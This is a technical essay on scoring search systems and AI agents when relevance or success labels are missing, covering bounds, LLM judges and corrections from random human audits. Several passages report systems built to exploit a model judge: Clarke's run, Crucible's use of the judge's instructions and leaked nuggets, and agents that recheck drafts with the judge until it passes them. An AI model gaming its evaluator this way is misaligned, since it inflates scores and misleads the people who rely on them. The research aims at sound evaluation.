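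In the leave-out simulations, the bootstrap had the smallest typical error on all three collections, though by a small margin. Its effect on rankings was mixed. Average tau was 0.83 with the bootstrap, 0.80 when unjudged documents counted as not relevant, and 0.77 when Fröbe and colleagues deleted them. But on ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion web pages, tau was 0.72 with the bootstrap and 0.82 when unjudged documents counted as not relevant.

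The bootstrap does not use the content of unjudged documents. A language model could read and label them, but whether to trust those labels is a separate question. Inferred AP does not help with a new system's documents from outside the pool, because they never had an inclusion probability.

### When the worst case is not the worst

Fröbe and colleagues show that the true nDCG can lie outside the range found by counting every unjudged document first as worthless and then as excellent. Suppose a run returns a document with grade 1 followed by an unjudged one, and no other document is known to be relevant. If the second document is worthless, the ordering is perfect and nDCG is 1.00. If it has grade 2, it should have come first, and nDCG is 0.80, which is below the supposed lower limit of 1.00. With grades up to 3, the limits that hold in every case are 0.09 and 1.00, which are too far apart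 to be useful.

A new relevant document changes both the run's own total and the standard it is compared against. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper describe the same problem for average precision in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, since average precision depends on R, the number of relevant documents. Rank-biased precision avoids this problem because the weight of each rank is fixed in advance, whatever else the collection contains.

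The limits for average precision and nDCG show how large the error could be, but the actual error is often smaller. Yang (2019), in *Improving the Reliability and Robustness of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, found that uncertainty in these measures could be very high when many documents were unjudged, but that the effect was smaller in practice. Yang still recommends publishing the residual from a measure like rank-biased precision alongside them. A small residual means that unjudged documents could change the rank-biased precision score only slightly. For example, Moffat and colleagues score a run from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track at 0.630 with a residual of 0.016.

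Evaluators often omit the residual when they average over tasks. Park notes in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* that they present the mean of the lower scores as the system's score. Averaging the upper scores as well would preserve the range. Park offers a narrower interval that assumes each unjudged document is relevant with the same probability q. The expected score is then the lower score plus q times the residual, and chance variation shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

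With 50 tasks, only the top ten documents judged, a persistence of 0.8 and q = 0.5, the documents below rank 10 add 0.054 to the average score, give or take 0.005. Without the assumption about q, they could add anything from 0 to 0.107. If q is actually 0.1, they add 0.011, which is far outside the first interval, and adding more tasks would only narrow that interval around the wrong value.

### Why a label is missing

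Whether an evaluator can ignore missing labels depends on why they are missing. Labels are "missing at random" if, among items that match on everything the evaluator has recorded, the chance of having no label doesn't depend on what the label would have been. A random draw of items to label guarantees this, and in a stratified sample it holds within each stratum.

Labels are not missing at random when the reason they are missing is related to what they would have been. An expert may give up on a transcript because the agent's work is too tangled to follow, and tangled work is probably more likely to have failed. A model judge may refuse a transcript because it contains dangerous instructions, which are what the evaluator wanted to count. Missing labels of this kind also cause pool bias.

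The difference is easy to see in a success rate. Suppose experts have judged 100 of an agent's 500 transcripts and found 60 successes. If nobody knows how those 100 came to be chosen, the other 400 might all be failures or all be successes. With s successes found, u transcripts unjudged and N in total, the true rate θ satisfies

$$\frac{s}{N} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{s+u}{N}$$

which here means 60/500 = 12% to 460/500 = 92%. Unlike the limits on nDCG, these hold without exception, apart from mistakes in the labels themselves. If the evaluator drew the 100 transcripts at random, the rate is instead near 60%, give or take 9 points at 95% confidence. The labels are the same in both cases. Getting the worst-case bounds down to a range of 18 points would mean judging about 410 of the 500 transcripts.

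Between these extremes, the evaluator can state an assumption about the unjudged transcripts and show what follows from it. If a share p of the n judged transcripts succeeded, and a share p_u of the others did, then

$$\theta = \frac{n}{N}\,p + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)p_u$$

If there is good reason to think that between 40% and 70% of the unjudged transcripts succeeded, the overall success rate is between 44% and 68%. The same formula can be used to calculate how many unjudged transcripts must have succeeded for the agent to meet a required rate. For an overall rate of at least 50%, at least 47.5% of them must have succeeded, and the evaluator can then consider whether that is believable.

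### Scoring agents with gaps in their labels

Average precision, nDCG, bpref and rank-biased precision all need a ranking, and an agent's 500 transcripts have no natural order. If a scanner sorts them from most to least suspicious, an evaluator can use these measures to score the scanner, but not to estimate how often the agent misbehaves.

The methods for handling unjudged items carry over to AI evaluation better than the measures themselves. Rank-biased precision has a residual because each document carries a fixed weight. A success rate over 500 transcripts has one too, because each transcript has a weight of 1/500. If 400 are unjudged, the residual is 80 points, the distance from 12% to 92%. Deleting unjudged items corresponds to reporting the success rate among the judged transcripts alone, which is sound if they are a random sample but can be badly wrong otherwise.

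Filling in missing labels at random adds little to the success rate among the judged transcripts. If a program repeatedly labelled each of the 400 unjudged transcripts a success with probability 0.6, the overall rate would centre on 60% and vary by about 4 points either way. The correct margin for a random sample is 9 points. The simulated margin is too narrow because the program uses 60% as if it were the true rate, when it is an estimate from 100 transcripts.

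Evaluators should also report the share of items that have labels. Baillie, Azzopardi and Ruthven (2007), in *A Retrieval Evaluation Methodology for Incomplete Relevance Assessments*, propose calculating this share for every system and testing whether the differences are significant, as one does for scores. For the eight-document ranking, the share is 5/8. When unjudged items count as bad, Baillie et al. consider a system's lead weak if significantly more of its results were judged. A lead is more convincing if the winner had an equal or smaller share judged, because labelling its remaining items could raise its score but not lower it.

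The following invented figures for two agents show why the shares matter. The ranges are worst-case bounds.

| Agent | Judged | Successes | Rate among judged | Unjudged counted as failed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 of 500 | 270 | 60% | 54% | 54–64% |
| B | 300 of 500 | 195 | 65% | 39% | 39–79% |

B leads A by 5 points among the judged transcripts but trails by 15 if the unjudged ones count as failures. The ranges of possible scores overlap, so we can't tell which agent scores higher without more information about the unjudged transcripts. Judging the same share of each agent's transcripts would not make the comparison fair if the evaluator picked A's at random and B's because a scanner had flagged them.

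Few evaluators would announce that they had counted unread transcripts as safe, but several ordinary practices have that effect or a similar one.

| Practice | How it treats the missing labels |
|---|---|
| Experts read only flagged transcripts, then divide the confirmed violations by all transcripts | Everything unflagged is safe |
| A script records "no violation" when the model judge refuses or returns unreadable output | Those transcripts are safe |
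| A company treats every session without a user complaint as satisfactory | Silent users had no problem |
| A script records a failure when the grading program crashes | The agent failed |
| An evaluator drops transcripts that experts marked "can't tell" | They are like the rest |

If software treats missing judgments as zeros, it can make an agent look less capable by undercounting successes and safer by undercounting violations. The evaluator also needs to distinguish between a grader running out of time, which leaves a transcript unjudged, and an agent running out of time. If the rules require the agent to finish within an hour and it doesn't, the transcript counts as judged, with the label "failed".

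Each item can be marked yes, no or unjudged, with a reason recorded for every unjudged item, so that such gaps stay visible. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of the 500 transcripts at random, but experts can't decide on 10 of them. Of the other 90, 54 are successes. Reporting 54/90 = 60% assumes that the undecided transcripts have the same success rate as the rest. Counting them first as failures and then as successes gives 54% and 64% for the sample. Extending each end by the usual margin of error for a random sample gives a range of about 45% to 72% for all 500. Because the sample was random, this margin accounts for the 400 transcripts that nobody read, and only the 10 undecided ones need to be counted both ways.

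## Letting a language model fill in missing judgments

The scoring methods in the previous section handle unjudged items without using their content. A language model can read and label all of these items quickly, but the evaluator then has to deal with its errors, which may favour some systems over others, particularly if a system contains the same model as the judge.

### Asking for a label

The evaluator gives the model written instructions and the item to judge. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) defined four grades, from 0 for a passage unrelated to the query to 3 for one devoted to it that contains the exact answer. They added two judged examples of each grade, then the query and the unjudged passage. The model had to explain its reasoning and put the grade alone on the last line so that a script could extract it.

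Instructions can also break the decision into parts. For the TREC 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues had the judge grade passages by subtopic, as the assessors did. Merely mentioning a subtopic did not count, and unrelated material lowered the grade.

### Two gap-filling studies from 2024

Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin tested their method on three years of TREC's Deep Learning track. They deleted up to 90% of the relevant labels at random, had a model replace them, and compared the resulting ranking of runs with the original. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings with 90% deleted.

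| Collection | Gaps counted as not relevant | Filled by Vicuña-7B | Filled by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2021 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The test was easier than real gap-filling because every deleted label belonged to a relevant passage. The judge could never wrongly accept an irrelevant passage, so one that called everything relevant would have done well. Scores were also less reliable than rankings. On the 2023 collection, a keyword system's nDCG was 0.26 with the full human labels and 0.27 with GPT-3.5 filling the gaps, but 0.16 with Vicuña.

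In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic design, a leave-out test on 28 runs from a TREC track on conversational search. For each run, they had a model replace the judgments deleted with it, then checked how far the run moved in the ranking. With ChatGPT as the judge, runs with more unjudged passages in their top ten moved further.

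This happened because ChatGPT graded more leniently than the assessors. In a test set of 917 passages, the assessors gave the top grade to 23 and ChatGPT gave it to 222. Suppose two search systems each return five relevant documents in their top ten. People have judged all ten of the older system's documents, so it scores 0.5. Four of the newer system's documents have no label. Only two of those are relevant, but a lenient model accepts all four, so the newer system scores 0.7 instead of 0.5.

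When ChatGPT labelled the whole pool instead, its leniency applied to every run. Its best version ranked the runs much as the assessors had (tau from 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the measure), although it had low agreement with them on which documents were relevant (kappa 0.27). Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore advise relabelling the whole pool when a new system has many gaps. For the same reason, someone evaluating agents should not compare last year's agent, judged by experts, with this year's, judged by a model.

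### People judge the top, a model judges the rest

The models in those studies are long out of date, but evaluators still have to decide how to divide the work. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, propose a procedure for building a collection from scratch:

1. Pool the top ten documents from every run.
2. Have people judge those that any run ranked in its top three.
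3. Give a model the human labels for the task, either as examples or as raw material for a written description of what counts as relevant.
4. Have a model label the rest of the pool, using the examples or the description.

They tested the procedure on collections that already had human labels. For each pair of runs, they checked whether the hybrid labels led to the same conclusion as the full human labels about whether the runs differed significantly. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the two sets of conclusions, which is 1 if all the conclusions match and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

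| Labels used | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, top three | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Plus model, general instructions only | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Plus model, one relevant example | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Plus model, written description | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

When the model had only general instructions, adding its labels gave worse results than leaving the lower ranks unjudged. Guidance from the human labels made the model's labels useful on the two collections of short passages. On TREC-8, whose documents are much longer, no version matched the shallow human pool. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Transcripts are usually even longer than TREC-8 documents, so an evaluator should run the same comparison before assuming that extra model labels help.

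Otero and Parapar also found that the choice of example could considerably change the accuracy of the labels on individual queries. Another weakness of the design is that the human labels all come from the top of the rankings, so measuring how often the model is wrong further down requires a random audit.

### Low agreement on labels, high agreement on rankings

The TREC 2025 RAG track had a separate task in which groups submitted relevance labels instead of search results. NIST received 36 runs from five groups, and Upadhyay and colleagues compared them with the assessors' grades on 22 tasks. The best runs agreed with the assessors at 0.30 to 0.34.

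This may not mean that they matched the assessor's grade a third of the time. The track's overview describes counting "pairwise agreement, ties, and disagreements" but gives no formula. Ties would make sense if the organisers compared pairs of passages and checked whether the run and the assessor ranked the same one higher. That would also explain why two runs have an agreement figure but no kappa, which the organisers calculated only for labels on the 0-to-4 scale. With only five grades, many pairs are tied, so even a good judge might score well below 1.

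Kappa was also low, at 0.21 for the run with the highest agreement, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Some of this disagreement would also occur between people. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), which examined the previous year's track, points out that there is no figure for agreement between human assessors to compare with. It found that the assessors were stricter than the model, but that in some cases the researchers' own reading was closer to the model's.

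The organisers' own ensemble of models had an agreement of only 0.27 and a kappa of 0.18, yet its labels ranked the track's 46 search runs much as the assessors did. Tau between the two rankings, calculated from the published nDCG scores for the top 30 passages, is about 0.92. Among the ten runs that the assessors ranked highest, it is only 0.51.

Rankings can stay much the same despite a model's poor labels, just as they do when human judges disagree, mainly because many of the errors affect systems similarly and averaging over tasks cancels much of the rest. How closely the rankings match can depend on the measure, though. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, earlier work on Portuguese collections found similar rankings with nDCG but not with precision or recall in the top ten.

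### The case for model labels

Human judging is slow. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that a typical TREC track takes about six contractors two to four weeks, not counting training them and writing the software. A model can label the same pool almost at once, so the evaluator can include more tasks.

Models also tend to be consistent. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites large experiments in which they often agreed with themselves more than human annotators did. If the model and instructions stay fixed, an evaluator can judge this year's system under the same conditions as last year's. This makes it easier to cover systems that had no part in the original pool. *UMBRELA* (2024), which introduced the model judge of that name, presents filling in these missing judgments as one of its uses. However, a consistent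 judge can still make the same mistake every time.

A model can also judge material that outsiders are not allowed to see. Dietz and colleagues describe how the company Valence uses a model to score private workplace coaching sessions, so that no reviewer has to read them.

The strongest evidence is the correlation between system rankings based on model judgments and those based on human judgments. A 2023 study with GPT-3.5 found a tau of 0.86 on one TREC track, close to the 0.89 reported above for UMBRELA. The UMBRELA researchers concluded that its labels could replace manual ones for comparing runs, and that human help with the labelling brought no obvious benefit.

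That evidence does not extend to absolute scores. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to scores from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track and estimated that using GPT-4 instead of people as the judge raised nDCG by about 0.21. Systems built on GPT gained an extra 0.03 in average precision, but their extra gain in nDCG was too small to distinguish from chance.

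### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff's objection would apply even to a very accurate model judge. It starts from the observation that searching and judging are the same problem, since both require a prediction of which documents are relevant. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A score measures how closely a system's output matches the answer key.
2. If a model writes the key, a perfect score means perfect agreement with that model.
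3. Where a better system correctly departs from the model, the key marks it wrong.
4. Where a system contains the model and repeats its mistakes, the key marks it right.
5. So once systems become about as good as the judge, a higher score may mean only that a system resembles it more closely.

Suppose ten documents are relevant to a task, and the judge accepts eight of them and two that aren't. Scored against the judge's labels, a perfect system that returns the ten relevant documents gets a precision of 0.8. A system that returns exactly what the judge accepts gets 1.0, although its true precision is 0.8. Similarly, a model judge may fail an agent whose correct repair it can't follow, and pass one that kept checking its drafts with the same model until the model accepted them.

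Soboroff saw a version of this in 2001 when testing what happened if randomly chosen documents from the pool counted as relevant. The best systems looked like the worst. In the TREC-8 pool, an average of 11 systems had returned each relevant document and 3 had returned each non-relevant one. A later analysis explained that random labels therefore favoured systems that returned the same documents as the others, while the best systems lost credit for relevant documents that few others found.

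In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz examine a run that Clarke's team designed to exploit a model judge and entered in the 2024 RAG track. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked the best using further model comparisons. The run placed fifth with UMBRELA, a model judge, and 28th with human assessors.

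Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone used the judge. They reordered every run in the track by UMBRELA's labels, then scored the reordered runs once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human labels. The table gives tau between the two resulting system rankings, with the top systems chosen by their human scores.

| Systems compared | Original runs | Reordered runs |
|---|---|---|
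| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered runs, tau was −0.40, which means UMBRELA and the human judges ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Only 27 tasks had human judgments, so chance may account for some of the disagreement among runs with similar scores. Chance is less likely to explain the inflated scores, since twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges.

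This is circularity, in which the evaluation feeds back into the system being evaluated. Dietz and colleagues compare it to defining the top ten results of a keyword search as the relevant documents, which would automatically give that search method perfect precision. Their catalogue lists 14 such problems, with ways to measure or reduce each. For example, models tend to prefer text from models in their own family. People who see a model's label before judging tend to accept it even when it is wrong, so Dietz and colleagues suggest planting false labels to see whether people notice. Evaluators also tend to validate judges on old systems, although the judges are meant to recognise better ones in the future.

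### Replies to the ceiling argument

Human labels also put a ceiling on the performance that can be measured, as Soboroff acknowledges. Parry and colleagues estimated this ceiling for a TREC collection by scoring new assessors against the original ones. No answer key can measure performance beyond its own, which leaves open whose judgment should define success. Soboroff argues that human performance is the right ideal for search engines because they exist to serve people. That argument works less well for a task such as finding a subtle bug, where a model may notice something that an expert misses. For such tasks, it is better to rely on evidence that neither the model nor the expert controls, such as whether the repaired program passes hidden tests.

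Another reply is that the judge may have information the systems lack, such as human labels for the task, a reference answer or the results of hidden tests. Soboroff accepts that such a judge can produce a useful measurement. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that a judge with no extra information is just another system, and the informed judge keeps its advantage only while developers can't get the same information.

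*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) suggests that a judge might be too expensive to use as a search system. It concedes that the expense is not a barrier if someone uses the judge only to reorder a few documents at the end, as Clarke's team did. An agent does much the same when it asks a model to check its final answer before submitting it.

Supporters can also point out that systems containing the judge may deserve higher scores. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, reordering runs by UMBRELA's labels consistently improved them according to human assessors. A separate run, which used a model to reorder the track's baseline, moved from ninth to fourth place under human judging. Developers therefore have good reason to put model judges inside their systems, but the same judge can't then be trusted to measure how much it helped.

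Model labels may still be suitable for rough comparisons among systems that don't use the judge. But these replies don't support using the labels alone to choose the best of several strong systems or to report how often a system succeeds.

### A system with inside knowledge

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much a system could gain by knowing parts of its evaluation. The experiment used 19 report-writing tasks from a 2024 TREC track, with ten million news documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each task, assessors had written the nuggets, usually 10 to 20 questions with answers, without help from a language model. Auto-ARGUE, running on Llama 3.3 70B, checked the reports for nuggets and for citations that supported the text.

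Their system, Crucible, used the same Llama model. It retrieved 20 documents, wrote its own nuggets from them, extracted sentences that answered those nuggets, and assembled the sentences into a report. Dietz and colleagues then gave Crucible two kinds of inside information.

First, they let Crucible use Auto-ARGUE's own instructions to discard sentences that would fail. Filtering by the citation check raised the citation support score by 18% to 20%. Adding a filter on the source passages increased the gain to between 24% and 33%. Nugget recall generally fell because the filters could only remove material.

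Second, they replaced Crucible's nuggets with the real ones, as if it had predicted them all. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. With both kinds of knowledge, Crucible could reach 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

Perfect prediction is an extreme case, and the experiment didn't measure how close an ordinary system would come to it. Crucible did produce some overlap independently. For a task about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it wrote a nugget that matched one of the assessors', about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. Overlap is likely to be greater when a model also drafts the official nuggets.

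The two leaks have different remedies. Replacing the model judge with people would not stop a system from benefiting if it knew the nuggets, because its report really would contain the listed facts, even if it left out others that matter to a reader. Knowing the judge's instructions, however, mainly helps a system anticipate that judge's mistakes.

The filtering did bring some real improvement. In later TREC 2025 entries, it raised support from 0.83 to 0.99 in the track scored with Auto-ARGUE. The team's different methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99 in that track, so the model's scores had reached their ceiling. People could still tell the methods apart when they judged citations in the RAG track, where the team's entries ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

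### Checks before relying on a model judge

An evaluator can start with a judge from a model family that none of the tested systems use. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026), which combines human and model labels for searches of a company's email, reports that a search system built on the judge's base model did not rank first. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the judge could still have raised that system's score. Dietz and colleagues suggest using several judges and leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system being scored. Different model families share much of their training data, so they may still share biases.

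Running two judges can reveal favouritism. Suppose judge 1 is related to agent A and passes 70% of A's transcripts and 60% of B's. Judge 2 is related to agent B and passes 62% of A's and 64% of B's. Agent A leads by 10 points under judge 1 and trails by 2 under judge 2. This 12-point difference suggests that at least one judge favours the agent it is related to, but finding out which requires expert labels.

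The evaluator should also calculate agreement separately for the top systems, since overall tau can be high even when those systems are ranked in the wrong order. With only four agents, tau is of little use, and the evaluator should instead compare the judge's errors on each agent's transcripts. Suppose experts have read 50 random transcripts from each of the two best agents, A and B, and found 25 failures for each. If the judge marks 3 of A's failures and 10 of B's as successes, and marks every real success correctly, its success rates will be 56% for A and 70% for B, although the experts found 50% for both. Correcting the rates for such errors is a separate statistical step.

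Finally, the evaluator can withhold the labels, the nuggets, and the judge's identity and instructions from developers. *Insider Knowledge* recommends platforms that run submitted systems without revealing these details, as TREC's Auto-Judge track does. Keeping nuggets secret gives little protection if they are easy to guess. To check, the evaluator can ask a model that hasn't seen them to write its own list for each task, then count how many nuggets match. If the model reproduces 12 of 15, the secret list needs facts that are harder to predict.

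## Correcting a model judge with a random human audit

Experts can label a random sample of the transcripts that a model judge has labelled. Comparing the two sets of labels gives an estimate of the judge's average error, which the evaluator can then subtract from the rate calculated from the judge's labels.

### Adding the average difference

Suppose an agent has produced N transcripts. Let ŷ_i be the judge's verdict on transcript i (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and let y_i be the verdict an expert would give. Experts read a random sample S of n transcripts. The corrected success rate is

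$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average over all the transcripts. The second is the average human-minus-model difference in the audit.

For example, a judge passes 350 of one agent's 500 transcripts, or 70%. Experts read 100 of the 500.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 53 | 13 | 66 |
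| **Judge fails** | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| **Total** | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The experts overturn 13 of the judge's passes and 3 of its fails, so the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's is (3 − 13)/100 = −0.10. The corrected pass rate is 70% − 10% = 60%. The experts' verdicts alone would give 56%. The estimates differ because the judge passed 66% of the audited transcripts but 70% of all transcripts, which suggests that the audit happened to draw slightly too few successes.

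The corrected rate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Because the sample is random, the average difference in the audit equals, on average, the average difference over all N transcripts. Therefore

$$E[\hat\theta] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

and the judge's verdicts cancel. If the judge had passed everything, its rate would be 100% and the average difference −44 points, which gives 56%, the same as the audit alone.

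A good judge makes the estimate more precise. For a random sample from a fixed set, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{V}{n}}$$

where V is the variance of whatever the evaluator averages over the sample. For the experts' labels, V is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246. For the differences, it is 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.15. The standard errors are 4.4 points for the audit alone and 3.5 for the corrected rate. Without the judge, the experts would have to read about 146 transcripts to get down to 3.5 points. (The ratio of the variances suggests 164, but that figure applies only if the judge has labelled far more than 500 transcripts.) A judge that tossed a coin would raise V to about 0.50 and the standard error to 6.3 points, which is worse than having no judge.

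Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It is a special case of an older and more general formula called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW):

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-m_i)\right]$$

Here R_i is 1 if experts audited transcript i and 0 otherwise, π_i is the transcript's inclusion probability, and m_i is a prediction of the expert's label. Dividing by π_i is the Horvitz-Thompson weighting used earlier for random samples. The prediction can use anything known before the audit, such as the judge's verdict and the transcript's length. It must not use the expert's label for the same transcript, so evaluators usually split the transcripts into groups and predict each group's labels with a model fitted to the other groups. Setting m_i = ŷ_i and π_i = n/N gives the first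 formula.

### How much weight to give the judge

Pass rates from the audit predict the expert's verdict better than the judge's raw verdict does. Experts passed 53 of the 66 audited transcripts that the judge passed (80%) and 3 of the 34 that it failed (9%). Using 0.80 and 0.09 as the predictions instead of 1 and 0 gives a corrected rate of 58.9% and lowers the standard error to about 3.3 points.

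An extension of PPI called PPI++ reaches the same figure by giving the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_S + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_S\right)$$

The bars stand for averages over the audit or over all the transcripts. A weight of 0 gives the estimate from the audit alone (56%), a weight of 1 gives plain PPI (60%), and the best weight in this example is about 0.71. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard estimator can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. In the paper's simulations, where judges were right 60% to 80% of the time, PPI++ typically gave confidence intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. The weight has to be estimated from the audit, though, and that estimate may be poor if the audit is small.

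### Correcting with fixed error rates

An older correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, came from medical screening tests. It starts from the formula given earlier for an assessor's measured rate, p = f + (s − f)θ, where s and f are now the chances that the judge passes a real success and a real failure. (Sensitivity is s and specificity is 1 − f.) Solving for θ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

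In the audit, s is 53/56 = 0.95 and f is 13/44 = 0.30, so the corrected rate is about 62%.

Dividing by s − f magnifies any error in the numerator, severely when the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction is less precise than plain PPI for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect.

They also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each of three pairs of models, they took 414 to 494 comparisons, used the human votes on a tenth of them, and had two model judges label the rest. The average 90% interval for the win rate was 76 to 96 points wide with the older correction and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Uncorrected intervals based on the judge's verdicts never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. But PPI++ probably gained nothing from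 the judges here, because a simple interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide.

The older correction is attractive because s and f seem to be fixed properties of the judge, so an evaluator could measure them once and use them for every later agent.

### When the judge's errors depend on the transcript

Reusing s and f is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens when the errors differ between agents. It assumes the judge doesn't know which agent it is grading. The judge's errors can still depend on the transcript's length, the type of task or the number of tool calls, and agents produce different transcripts.

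They quote an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert labels and model verdicts for agents that use websites. The table gives the model judges' sensitivity.

| Judge | Shortest third of transcripts | Third that were long or hit the length cap |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The earlier analysis also estimated s and f on all the agents except one and used them to correct the remaining agent's rate. The errors in the corrected rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't prove that length alone causes the drop.

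They also derived the size of the error. Suppose the judge's rates are s₀ and f₀ on the transcripts used to measure them, but s_a and f_a on agent a's transcripts. With enough data, the corrected rate for agent a is wrong by

$$B_a = \frac{\theta_a(s_a-s_0)+(1-\theta_a)(f_a-f_0)}{s_0-f_0}$$

Suppose an evaluator measures s₀ = 0.9 and f₀ = 0.1 on short transcripts. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks but writes long transcripts, in which the judge recognises only 70% of the successes. The error is 0.6 × (−0.2)/0.8 = −0.15, so A's corrected rate is 45%. Agent B writes short transcripts, so its corrected rate of 50% is accurate, and B wrongly ranks above A. Measuring s₀ on more short transcripts wouldn't help, because 0.9 is already correct for them. Taking a majority vote over repeated judge calls may not help either. Voting makes the judge more accurate on transcripts it usually gets right and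 less accurate on those it usually gets wrong, so the bias can grow or shrink.

Their main benchmark is semi-synthetic and has four agents. They ran 250 simulations, with these results:

| Method | Largest bias for any agent | Average absolute error | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensitivity and specificity | 0.245 | 0.168 | 1.6% |
| AIPW with a uniform random audit | Below 0.003 | 0.023 | 93.9% |
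| AIPW with an uneven random audit | Below 0.003 | 0.021 | 95.0% |

In the 250 simulations, the fixed correction never recovered the full ranking of the four agents, while the audited estimates usually did. The fixed correction used the exact error rates for the transcripts it was calibrated on, so all of its bias came from applying those rates to other transcripts.

One possible fix is to measure s and f separately for each kind of transcript. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues defined 48 kinds by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and used a kind's rates only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the qualifying kinds covered only 21% of the transcripts to be evaluated. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, and the average error fell from 0.188 to 0.077. AIPW with a random audit of 12% of the transcripts had an error of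 0.018 to 0.020 throughout. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many transcripts they evaluated, so it is unclear which approach needed fewer labels.

In theory, three model judges can replace the human labels, because their error rates can be calculated from their pattern of agreement if their mistakes are independent. But judges built on the same model tend to share mistakes. In simulations, the average error of this method rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as the judges' mistakes became more dependent, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for a 10% random audit. Ameur and colleagues recommend the audit as the default when there is money for human labels, with a panel of judges as an additional check.

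They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real agents with live model judges. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) doesn't test these corrections, but it does show how large a real judge's error can be. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations with agents that could change airline bookings and retail orders. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each agent had handled the request correctly. Two people labelled a stratified sample of 120 conversations, weighted to represent all 2,160.

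The judge passed about 95% of the conversations, while people would have passed about 57%. It wrongly passed an estimated 40% of all the conversations and wrongly failed 2%. It gave the same verdict 98% of the time when asked twice, so repeating the question would not have exposed these errors.

### How many transcripts to audit

The size of the audit depends on how well the judge predicts the experts' labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human labels that would give the required precision without a judge. Let ρ be the correlation between the experts' labels and the best prediction from the judge's. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human labels needed when the judge has labelled N items:

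$$n = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\dfrac{1}{n^*}-\dfrac{\rho^2}{N}}$$

If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, the evaluator needs 93 human labels when the judge has labelled 400 items and 65 when it has labelled 2,000. The number never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge labels. Extra labels from a weak judge save almost no human labels. If n* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the judge's labels from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed only from 95 to 92.

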